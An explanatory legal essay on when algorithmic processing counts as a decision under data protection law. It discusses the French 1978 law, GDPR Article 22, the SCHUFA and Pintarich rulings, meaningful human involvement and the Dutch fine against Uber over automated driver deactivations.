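# When an algorithm counts as part of a decision: the rules of states and international bodies

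## How algorithms enter decisions and how the law began to respond

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, a decision about a person. It raises the legal question of how much the software must contribute before special rules apply. In July 2026, China's president raised a version of this question in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026): "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" Banks use such software to grant or refuse credit, employers use it to pick candidates, and governments use it to sort visa applications or look for tax fraud. In many of these settings, people can reasonably disagree about whether a person or the computer made the decision.

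### From data to effect

The decision comes at the end of several steps. An organisation gathers data about a person. Software uses the data to infer a profile, a set of assumptions about what the person is like or will probably do. A formula turns the profile into a score, such as the estimated chance that a borrower will repay. Somebody chooses a cut-off, and the software compares the score with it and issues a recommendation. An employee may sign off the recommendation before the organisation grants or refuses the loan.

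*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), a legal study of the EU's first rule on the subject, divides profiling into two parts: making a profile and then treating someone in light of it. The rule restricted only the second part, and Bygrave noted that the vast majority of data protection laws had nothing specific on the first. The rule therefore applied late, after other people had already made important choices, the clearest example being the cut-off. A manager may set the cut-off with great care, but she sets it for everyone at once, usually before seeing any applications, so she has not considered anyone's individual case.

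A hypothetical employer receives 1,000 applications. Recruitment software scores them all and rejects the 600 with the lowest scores without anyone reading them. It ranks the other 400 and passes the list to a recruiter, who follows the ranking 95% of the time.

No person is involved in rejecting the 600 applicants below the cut-off, even though the one ranked 401st may have scored only slightly lower than the one ranked 400th. A person handles the other 400 at the end of the process, but it is hard to say what she adds. If she follows the ranking for 95% of them and departs from it for the other 20 people, she may have read every file and mostly found the ranking sound, or she may have clicked down the list and stopped only where something looked odd. To tell which, one would have to know how long she spent on each file, what she saw besides the rank, and how her employer would have reacted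 had she departed from the ranking 200 times.

Software can inform the person who decides, steer that person, or replace them. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) found cases of all three in European governments' use of software for migration and asylum. Language recognition in asylum procedures informs the official by providing evidence that can be weighed with the rest. Norway's immigration directorate lets software decide some family immigration and citizenship applications, but only to approve them. A caseworker handles the others.

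Tools that steer a decision without making it are harder to classify. Between 2015 and 2020 the British Home Office ran a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor, and officials gave the riskier groups more scrutiny. When two campaigning organisations challenged it, the Home Office answered that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". That was correct in a narrow sense, but Palmiotto reports that applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer for an answer, and the sorting very likely contributed. In August 2020, before a court could hear the case, the Home Office promised to stop using the tool. The full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

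The invented employer's software plays two of these roles, replacing the recruiter for 600 people and steering her for 400. If she read all the files before looking at the scores, the same software and scores would only inform her. The role depends on how people use the system, which is one reason a rule that sorts software by type will miss some cases.

### What a rule has to settle

Anyone who drafts a rule for such systems has to settle four questions.

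1. Is there a decision? The employer might say that ranking is preparation and that the only decision is the job offer.
2. How much did the software contribute? It may have done everything, as for the 600, or some hard-to-measure share, as for the 400.
3. How serious is the effect? Losing a job opportunity differs from seeing one advertisement instead of another.
4. Who answers for it? The recruiter can point to the ranking, the employer to the recruiter or to the firm that sold the software, and that firm to the way the employer used it.

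Much of the confusion in disputes comes from people answering different questions. The Home Office's defence of visa streaming answered the first question, while the campaigners' complaint that the tool discriminated by design was mostly about the third. A second British system shows how much the answers to these two questions can differ. Since 2019 the Home Office has used software to detect sham marriages by marking couples who plan to marry as green or red. Couples marked red are not formally refused anything, but according to Palmiotto the mark has led to interviews, house visits and delays of up to seventy days before the wedding.

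### The French law of 1978

The first rule came out of a dispute over government files in France. Early in 1974 the press and public reacted sharply to SAFARI, a government plan to use one identifier for each citizen across all public registers. The prime minister forbade departments to link any more files without his permission, and the government set up a commission to propose safeguards.

That body, the Commission informatique et libertés (1975), looked for people whom computers had harmed and found few. For instance, private agencies were offering to tell employers which workers to distrust, but had not yet computerised their files. But the number of computers in French public administration had more than doubled between 1970 and 1974, and the commission wanted to act at once because most safeguards would take effect only gradually. This is an unusual origin for a technology law, because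 the legislators were responding to a danger they expected but mostly had not seen.

According to *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020), the government's bill of August 1976 covered only courts and public administration. It would have barred them from basing a decision that involved an appraisal of human conduct solely on automated processing. Parliament extended the rule to private decisions and made it stricter for judges, but limited the ban to processing that defined a person's profile or personality.

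Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), contains two rules that differ mainly by one word. No court decision appraising human conduct may have automated profiling as its basis (*fondement*), and no administrative or private decision appraising human conduct may have it as its sole basis (*seul fondement*). A bank or a welfare office could thus use a profile if something else also supported the decision, but a judge could not base a judgment on one at all. Djeffal reads the rule for courts as banning even software that merely supports the judge. If that is right, the 1978 law already set two limits on automation, a strict one for courts and a looser one for everyone else, and it was the looser limit that later laws elsewhere adopted.

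The looser rule would probably cover the invented employer's 600 rejections, provided that the score amounts to a profile and appraises conduct. The 400 are doubtful, because the employer would say that the recruiter's own judgment was a second basis, and Article 2 has no test for whether she exercised any.

Article 3 instead gave everyone the right to know and to contest the information and reasoning behind automated processing when someone invokes the results against them. This right did not depend on the word "sole", so both an applicant who lost out in a ranking and one who was rejected could have used it.

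The parliamentary report on the bill, which Djeffal quotes, gives some of the reasons. The legislators had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States. They feared that decisions would lose their humane character, though they conceded that human decisions are fallible too. They also worried about a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". The law is dated 6 January 1978 and took full effect on 1 January 1980, according to the first annual report of CNIL, the data protection authority that the law created (*1er rapport annuel 1978-1980*, 1980).

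### The 1995 directive and the spread of the rule

For some time, hardly any other country followed France. The Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first international treaty on data protection, did not cover automated decisions. Bygrave names only Spain and Portugal as other countries with comparable provisions before the EU acted.

The European Commission's first proposal, in 1990, followed the French wording for administrative and private decisions closely and left out the stricter sentence on courts. After several rounds of redrafting it became Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive of 1995. Bygrave finds four conditions in it, all of which must hold:

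- someone makes a decision about a person;
- the decision has legal effects for that person or significantly affects them;
- it rests solely on automated data processing;
- the processing serves to evaluate "certain personal aspects", such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

The second condition was new, as the French article had no explicit threshold for how serious the effect had to be. The directive also allowed exceptions for decisions made when entering into or carrying out a contract and for decisions authorised by law, with safeguards in both cases. Bygrave thought the principle was important but poorly drafted. He wrote that the right "resembles a house of cards", because it disappears if any one of the four conditions is not met.

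The Commission's commentary on its 1992 draft, which Bygrave quotes, describes practices close to those of the invented employer. The Commission wrote that it would be contrary to the principle to reject a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological evaluation, or to use such software to list applicants in order of preference solely on the basis of a personality test. On that view, the ranking of the 400 is also suspect if the recruiter has nothing else to go on. The draft later changed, so the commentary is only evidence of what the drafters had in mind.

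It also contains an early description of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Commission warned that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. This worry is about a person who defers to the machine, but the word "solely" in Article 15 suggests a process with no person in it. Article 15 can cover an official who defers in this way only if a signature without any real assessment counts as no human involvement, which is how Bygrave reads it.

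The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive and has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 keeps the word "solely", although the European Parliament had voted in 2014 for "solely or predominantly".

The rule spread beyond Europe, though Bygrave had doubted in 2000 that it would. The "safe harbor" agreement on data transfers between the EU and the United States, concluded that year, left the principle out, so he expected that the EU would not press it on other countries either. In 2018 the parties to Convention 108 agreed on a modernised text, Convention 108+, which gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having their views taken into consideration. When Djeffal surveyed the convention's members outside the EU two years later, he found bans on the early French model in Argentina, Morocco and Senegal,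 provisions close to the directive in Albania and Armenia among others, and versions of the GDPR rule in Liechtenstein and Mauritius. Morocco and Senegal had also kept the stricter French rule for courts. Mexico, Montenegro and Tunisia had no rule.

### Kinds of rule

These texts do not all have the same force. Binding law is law that a court or regulator can enforce. Statutes and EU regulations, such as the GDPR, bind people directly. An EU directive requires member states to pass their own laws, and a treaty binds the states that join it once it is in force. Convention 108+ did not yet bind any state when Djeffal wrote.

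Soft law consists of declarations, guidelines and recommendations that states or international bodies endorse without making them binding. Under a 1997 code of practice from the International Labour Office, decisions about a worker *should* not rest solely on automated processing of that worker's data. This is nearly the same as Article 15. A worker can quote the code to an employer or a union but cannot sue on the basis of the code alone. Official statements are weaker still. Xi's call to keep AI "always under human control" commits a government politically but contains no test to apply to a ranked list of job applicants.

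Binding rules also differ in what they regulate. Data protection rules cover the use of personal data. They bind the organisation that uses the data, whatever the technology, and give rights to the person concerned. AI rules cover the system itself. Palmiotto explains that the EU's AI Act is modelled on product safety law: the provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on data quality, transparency and human oversight before selling it. The person affected by the system has a smaller role, though Parliament added a right to an explanation. Administrative law rules cover the exercise of public power, including whether the official had authority to decide, used any discretion properly and gave the person a hearing.

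Bygrave places Article 15 somewhere between data protection law and administrative law, because it is part of a data protection law but regulates a type of decision, as administrative law does. He expected it to matter more for private companies than for governments, because citizens in many countries already had broad rights to appeal government decisions but no similar rights against a bank. The invented employer, if it is a private company, falls under the data protection rule and the AI rule. A ministry that hired staff with the same software would also have to comply with administrative law.

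Britain received more than 7.2 million applications from European residents who wanted to stay after Brexit, and used software to assign each one to a caseworker with suitable skills and experience. Palmiotto argues that such systems fall outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, because a human decides, and outside the AI Act's high-risk list, because the list does not mention them. The Commission saw little danger in that, reasoning that an official who received the wrong sort of case would pass it on. Palmiotto is less sure, since putting a case in the wrong category can do harm before anyone corrects it. She would rely instead on fundamental rights and the law of the particular sector.

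## What counts as a decision

An organisation can often claim that its software only did preparatory work and that a person made the decision later, as the Home Office did in defending visa streaming. If courts accept the claim, rules on automated decisions apply only to the last step, where a person is most likely to be present. Courts that also treat earlier steps as decisions need a way to determine which steps count, because almost everything in an office file contributes to some later decision. Courts in Europe and Australia have dealt with two difficult examples, a credit score that one company calculates and another uses, and a computer-generated letter that no official read.

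### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sells businesses scores of people's creditworthiness. To calculate a score, it groups a person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to delete some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

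After the data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU answered with a conditional yes, which it reached in four steps.

1. The GDPR does not define "decision", but Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and the preamble adds that a decision "may include a measure". The word is broad enough to include a score.
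2. SCHUFA calculates the score automatically, and this is profiling.
3. The lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score is too low, the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases. The score itself therefore affects the applicant significantly.
4. If the score were mere preparation and only the bank's refusal counted, there would be a gap in protection. The agency would escape the limits in Article 22. The applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, which would have made no decision, or get one from the bank, which generally does not know how the agency arrived at the score.

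The court concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The GDPR then prohibits the calculation unless an exception applies.

The third step is the most vulnerable because it makes the status of SCHUFA's score depend on what somebody else does afterwards. The same score is a decision if one bank follows it but only information if another weighs it against salary and collateral, and SCHUFA may not know which has happened. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and the CJEU settled the point by relying on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do.

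One can also object to the fourth step. A gap in the right to an explanation may be a reason to extend that right, which legislators could do without calling a calculation a decision. But the CJEU was also worried that the agency would escape the prohibition and the safeguards that go with the exceptions.

When the agency's score is treated as the decision, the condition that the decision rest "solely" on automated processing is met, because nobody at SCHUFA considers the individual score. Whether a bank employee reads the file then matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank draws on the score.

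The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the word "decision" broadly before the CJEU did. According to Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, it held in April 2023 that several processes on the Uber and Ola ride platforms were automated decisions, including assigning rides, rating drivers and calculating the probability that a driver was committing fraud. Some of these are final acts, while others, like the fraud scores, are closer to preparation.

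### How strongly, and on what evidence

The CJEU described the necessary influence in several ways. The bank "draws strongly" on the score, the score plays a "determining role", and a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". These are not equivalent in English, since a bank might draw strongly on scores and still lend to half the people with low ones. In German, the language of the case, the court used one word, *maßgeblich*, for both "strongly" and "determining". That word is closer to "decisive", which suggests that the court had a fairly high standard in mind. However, the court gave no percentage and did not explain who has to prove the influence.

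German courts have since interpreted this in different ways. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a survey of the case law, describes three regional courts that made it easy for claimants to show that the score was decisive. In Leipzig, an abstract risk that it would be decisive was enough. The Bayreuth court presumed a decisive influence because SCHUFA is central to the credit market, and left it to the agency to prove otherwise, though the claimant had also documented particular loan refusals. The Bamberg court relied on the commercial use of the score and on letters from banks. The Bayreuth court awarded €3,000 in damages, for several violations, and the Bamberg court €1,000. SCHUFA announced appeals in all three cases.

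The higher regional courts have been stricter. In a judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), a claimant in Nuremberg argued that the abstract danger of an automated decision was sufficient and that the agency should bear the burden of proof, but he lost. The fullest statement of the strict view is OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), a notice from the higher regional court in Munich that it intended to dismiss an appeal. The claimant wanted to stop SCHUFA from scoring him automatically at all. The judges said that a score which never leaves the agency is an internal matter with no effect on anyone, and that once a business receives it, a court must examine case by case whether the person deciding still exercises a choice or takes other things into account.

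The Munich judges doubted that scores determine the outcome of even most loan applications. German credit law requires lenders to consider other circumstances, such as income and assets. A lender may also refuse a loan solely because the applicant has defaulted on earlier payments, as this claimant had. A mail-order shop that receives a bad report will hardly ever turn the customer away, and will usually just ask for payment in advance. These are sensible reasons not to presume that the score is decisive, although a legal duty to consider income is weak evidence of how a lender handles 10,000 small online applications.

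The notice also suggests that SCHUFA could have its customers promise by contract not to rely exclusively on a negative score and always to consider additional factors. This would meet a test of exclusive reliance, but a bank can consider other factors and still let the score decide nearly every case. PayTechLaw more cautiously advises that lenders should be able to show an overall assessment in which the score plays only a supporting role.

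Austria's highest administrative court has ruled similarly. In Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a man had asked a credit agency to explain its scoring. The lower court found that a mail-order company had looked up his score in April 2019, and that a bad score *could* lead such a company to automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice. It upheld the data protection authority's order that the agency give him an explanation. On appeal, the agency questioned whether it was enough that it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision. The judges agreed that this was not enough and overturned the ruling in June 2026, because the lower court had made no findings about an actual decision concerning this man or its effect on him.

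This reopens part of the gap that worried the CJEU. To get an explanation from the agency, the customer must first establish that a shop or bank made a decision and that the score was decisive for it. The shop knows how it used the score and the agency knows how it calculated it, but the customer may know neither. If the website never offered him payment by invoice, he may not even know that he was refused something. But without some such requirement, every score in a database would be a decision, even if nobody ever used it, and the CJEU's condition about third parties would have no effect.

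Germany's Federal Court of Justice seemed to lean the same way at a hearing on 18 June 2026. Ad Hoc News (2026) reported the judges' preliminary view that calculating a score is not necessarily automated decision-making, and that the broad right to information applies only when it is. The ruling was scheduled for 21 October 2026.

Claimants who can point to a specific refusal have done better. OQ's case returned to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled in November 2025 that SCHUFA had to explain the specific factors and weights behind her score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. Earlier that year, the CJEU ruled in a case about a mobile operator that had refused an Austrian customer a contract. It confirmed that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated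 credit assessment* (2025). In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the agency KSV1870 from calculating a complainant's scores and passing them on for use in automated decisions without the complainant's consent, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports.

### Pintarich and the mental process

The opposite problem arose in an Australian tax case, in which an authority sent a letter that looked like a final decision and then denied having decided anything.

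In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer, Ian Celantano, spoke to both men and then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The computer generated a letter that Celantano did not read before it went out. The office agreed in the letter to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from his bank and paid in full. The office later described the letter as "issued in error" and in May 2016 cancelled only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest, in December 2014, and could not use it again.

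In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought that Pintarich had read the letter correctly, but two ruled against him. Both sides accepted that the tax office could cancel interest only by making a decision. The majority held that a decision requires "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. Celantano, the only authorised officer considering the request, had reached no conclusion on it. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority for such a large amount. The majority therefore found that there was no decision, whatever the letter conveyed.

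Justice Kerr, who dissented, challenged the second premise, which came from a refugee case where a tribunal member had clearly made up his mind and the only issue was when his decision became final. The majority accepted that the issue had been different and that the formula might not fit every context, but saw no reason not to use it here. Kerr also objected that an authority could disown a letter by proving that its officer had been thinking something else. The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair and create uncertainty, but said this was unlikely to happen often. Kerr doubted that, given how much officials and automated systems now depend on each other. Celantano had testified that there were "hundreds of template letters around".

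Kerr noted that Australian departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, and that some statutes expressly let a computer program make a decision that counts as the agency's own. He concluded that a definition requiring human thought no longer matches practice, and that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He proposed asking whether the conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. The office had decided on this test, because Celantano had authority, the request was on his desk, and the letter looked like the answer to it.

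The main difficulty with Kerr's approach is that the statute let the office cancel interest only if it was satisfied that certain conditions were met, such as special circumstances that made cancellation fair, and no one had considered them. Under a test based on appearances, the office could lose public money through a template error. Kerr replied that a mistaken decision is still a decision. It may be invalid, and there are procedures for correcting it, but the tax office had chosen not to argue the case on that basis. The statutes he cited may also count against him, because if Parliament had to provide expressly that a computer's output counts as a decision, one may infer that otherwise it does not.

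The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because it had insufficient prospects of success (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). The tax office then adopted the majority's requirement of a mental process in an official statement, which Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* called "troubling".

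The majority's test could not work in Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If every decision needs a mental process, there are no such decisions and the article would apply to nothing. The narrow reading helped the organisation in Pintarich's case, as it would have helped SCHUFA, but it could also help individuals. If the template had produced a penalty, the taxpayer would have argued that nobody had decided to impose it.

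### Deciding and executing a fixed rule

A&O Shearman's *Automated decision making is under scrutiny in the EU* points out that the CJEU's ruling does not bind British courts, because it came after Brexit. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has its own broad definition. Its draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, defines a decision as "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis", that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. Under this definition, even a video service's choice of what to recommend is a decision, though usually not a significant one.

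The ICO does not count a system as making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that people have set. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and its system rejects the others, the business made the decision. By contrast, a lettings platform makes an automated decision if it analyses a person's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks a lease, because the outcome depends on an evaluation of the person.

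The privacy specialists Kalev and Vranjanin defend a wider version of this exclusion in *Automated decision-making or automated decision-execution?*. They argue that when people have fixed precise criteria in advance, nothing is left to decide in the individual case, so the software only executes their decision and Article 22 should not apply. Otherwise a webmail service that rejects a wrong password would be making an automated decision with legal effects. They reason the same way about a recruitment tool that removes everyone with less than three years' experience, provided the job advertisement states the requirement. A tool that rates candidates or analyses their body language is different, in their view, because it makes an assessment of its own.

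Kalev and Vranjanin's password example is persuasive, but their general test, whether the logic is fully traceable and follows a flowchart, excludes too many systems. Biber describes systems that calculate housing and unemployment benefits from salary and other data using only if-then rules. These systems leave nothing to the machine's judgment, yet they determine people's incomes. A credit score can also come from a formula that people fixed in advance. Someone who writes a minimum-experience rule has not looked at the person it excludes, who may have two years and eleven months of excellent experience. Kalev and Vranjanin acknowledge that Saxony's data protection commissioner took the opposite view in 2019, treating the automated filtering of job applicants as automated decision-making even with predetermined criteria.

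The ICO's narrower exclusion avoids some of this because it depends on whether the system evaluates personal information. It is still hard to reconcile with another passage in the same guidance, under which designing or building a system does not count as meaningful human involvement because it happens long before anyone's case comes up. The person who writes a simple rule also does so long before any case comes up. The two passages are consistent only if the exclusion is limited to rules as trivial as the one about payment cards.

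### Score, cut-off and rejection email

Suppose an outside firm in the recruitment example calculates the scores and sells them to the employer. The score determines the outcome for all 600 applicants whom the software rejects, which exceeds the "almost all" in the SCHUFA ruling. If courts extend that ruling from credit to recruitment, the firm's scoring is a decision, and so is the employer's automatic rejection. If the employer runs the software itself, there is less need to treat the score as a separate decision, because the employer makes the rejection and can explain both the rejection and the score.

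It is harder to say whether the ranking of the other 400 applicants counts as a decision. The recruiter follows it 95% of the time, which is close to "almost all cases", but the Munich judges would ask whether she considered anything besides the rank. An applicant ranked 390th would also have to show that the ranking was decisive in her case, using records that only the employer has.

The cut-off is unlikely to count as a decision about an applicant, because the manager sets it for everyone at once. It matters legally because the employer may argue in defence that the manager decided and the software only carried out the decision. Under the ICO's guidance this defence should fail, because the software had to evaluate each applicant to produce the score. The defence is stronger for a plain three-year experience filter, and Kalev and Vranjanin disagree with the Saxon commissioner about this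 case.

The rejection email normally just communicates a result, but it can go wrong as Pintarich's letter did. If a template error sends a rejection to the applicant ranked 12th before the recruiter has looked at her file, nobody has rejected her by the majority's reasoning, while by Kerr's the rejection stands until someone corrects it. The majority's test would also mean that the employer sent 600 rejections to applicants at the bottom of the list without making a single decision. However, the Australian judges were concerned with a tax power and did not claim their test fits every case.

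## Decisions taken by software alone

The narrowest rules on automated decision-making apply only when no person is really involved in the decision. The best known is Article 22(1) of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or "similarly significantly" affect them. If a loan officer properly considers an application, the article does not cover her decision, even if a credit score influenced it. The exception is when the score itself counts as the decision, as in the SCHUFA ruling.

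The article applies when there is a decision, no real human involvement, and a serious enough effect. The GDPR dropped the 1995 directive's condition about evaluating personal aspects and mentions profiling only as an example, so the article can also cover software that acts on a plain fact about someone. However, it is disputed whether executing a fixed rule is a decision at all. The GDPR also added the word "similarly", so someone has to compare a practical effect with a legal one, and there is no scale for comparing, say, a week without income with the loss of a fishing licence.

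### How serious the effect must be

A legal effect changes a person's rights or legal status. The ICO gives the examples of refusing a visa, setting a tax bill and imposing a fine. Other effects qualify if they have an equivalent impact on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices. The GDPR's preamble and the ICO both give the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and e-recruiting without human intervention.

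Profiling that would not be significant on a video service can be significant for a different audience, such as children. In one of the ICO's examples, an online game profiles children while they play and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing. The ICO thinks this manipulation is likely to be significant.

The same decision can seriously affect one person and barely affect another. If a bank's software freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud, one customer may use a different card for a few days while another cannot pay the rent. The ICO advises organisations to apply the legal safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently tell who will be seriously affected and who will not.

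A Dutch court has considered whether official suspicion alone affects a person significantly. The case concerned SyRI, a government system that linked and analysed data to produce reports on people worth investigating for possible fraud. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague held, as Biber recounts, that such a report had no legal effect but did significantly affect a person's private life. The court ruled against SyRI on human rights grounds and left open whether a report met the GDPR's full definition. By similar reasoning, the red marks that the British Home Office puts on couples who plan to marry would probably have a significant effect too.

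Ride assignment on the Uber platform is harder to classify, because each assignment is worth very little but a few thousand make up a driver's income for the year. Article 22 of the GDPR refers to "a decision" in the singular and contains no method for adding decisions together. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that drivers had not shown that being matched with passengers by the platform affected them significantly, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed two years later and treated both ride assignment and price calculation as automated decisions under the GDPR. The question is likely to return to court, because the foundation WIE International has brought a collective claim against Uber over ride assignment and automated pay-setting. In the claim, as published by de Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary, the foundation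 alleges that Uber's system makes both kinds of decision without human intervention.

### Meaningful human involvement

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018, a decision can be "solely" automated even if a person takes part in it. Otherwise, an organisation could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to press a button. Metikoš (2023), in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, summarises the authorities' test. A person's involvement must be more than symbolic, and it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, decisions are still solely automated if, for example, an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. A decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and takes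 other factors into account before deciding, according to a passage that Zwenneblog (2022) quotes.

The guidelines interpret the GDPR but do not bind courts. Britain has gone further by putting the idea into statute. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, *Automated processing and significant decisions*, in force since 5 February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone who applies this test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The article does not explain why, but the ICO's draft guidance notes that profiling is often so complex that reviewers find it difficult to explain or challenge the result. Heavy use of profiling is therefore a reason to doubt that the reviewer contributed much.

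According to the ICO, someone has to review each decision before it takes effect, while they can still change it, and the organisation should keep a record of how they were involved. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed, and neither is a right to complain afterwards. In one example, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO regards this as a decision without meaningful human involvement.

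Its example of sufficient involvement is surprisingly modest. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The manager apparently looks only at the system's records, so it is not clear that he considers the "other factors" mentioned in the EU guidelines. The example probably still works because anyone can understand a list of arrival times, and a manager is free to decide that three late arrivals in a snowstorm do not deserve a warning.

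Regulators, courts and the people who advise companies look for several signs that a reviewer's involvement is real:

- she has the authority to reach a different result;
- she is competent to judge both the case and the software's output;
- she has the relevant information about the person, and not only a score;
- she has enough time for each case;
- she sometimes departs from the output.

The ICO's guidance covers a reviewer's authority, competence and information. Its standard of competence is high, since the reviewer should be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. Few recruiters know how their ranking software works, and a vendor that treats the method as a trade secret will not tell them. Taken literally, this criterion would make many decisions count as solely automated even though a person had reviewed them conscientiously. The ICO presents its criteria as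 things a reviewer "should" do, which leaves some room to accept reviews that don't fully meet them.

The ICO's list does not include the time a reviewer spends on each case or how often she departs from the software's output. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a company blog post, treats both as relevant. Both are attractive as evidence because an organisation can measure them, but they need interpretation. A reviewer may agree with the software in 99% of cases because the software is very good. But if she has agreed 10,000 times in a row, at twenty seconds a case, it is hard to believe she was deciding anything.

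### The Uber fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator CNIL on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), one of their grievances was that software disconnected drivers from the platform, sometimes permanently. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), led the investigation. The AP ruled on other parts of the complaint before it ruled on the deactivations. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

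That ruling concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems monitored how drivers behaved and how passengers rated them. If the software flagged possible fraud, it suspended the driver's account. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, Reuters) gives the examples of drivers who seemed to take unnecessary detours to raise the fare and drivers who seemed to accept trips they did not intend to complete. Low ratings could also lead to a suspension, and persistently low ratings to permanent deactivation.

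The AP found that no person took part in these decisions, a "complete absence of human intervention" in CNIL's words. The effect was significant because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money through Uber. The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. In August 2026 the AP announced a fine of €824,990,000, the second largest under the GDPR after a €1.2 billion fine against Meta. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in a statement that "these decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

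Uber called the fine disproportionate. It said that its policies included human review and a way for drivers to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. The AP maintains that software sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings, but Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that Uber said it *no longer* did so, which would imply that it once had, though a journalist's paraphrase is only weak evidence of an admission. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* identifies this factual dispute as the one that an appeal would test.

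The defence looks weaker for temporary suspensions. If a driver can only dispute a suspension after it has begun, the review comes too late for Verdier, who wanted a person to review the suspension before it began. Uber's point that suspensions were usually brief is about how serious the effect was. It might be somewhat persuasive for a suspension of an hour, but much less so for one that costs a driver a week's income.

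Uber also pointed out that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, and the AP has not published a total for all the drivers affected. The AP based the fine on Uber's turnover. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) puts it at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, compared with a maximum of 4%.

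In October, the European Data Protection Board, through which the EU's national regulators cooperate, published a summary titled *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. By then Uber had stopped the practices and appealed, and no court had given a final ruling.

### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

The word "solely" was fairly easy to apply in the case that led to the fine, because the AP found that no person was involved in the process. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ruled on a harder case, in which Uber said that two employees had made the final decision.

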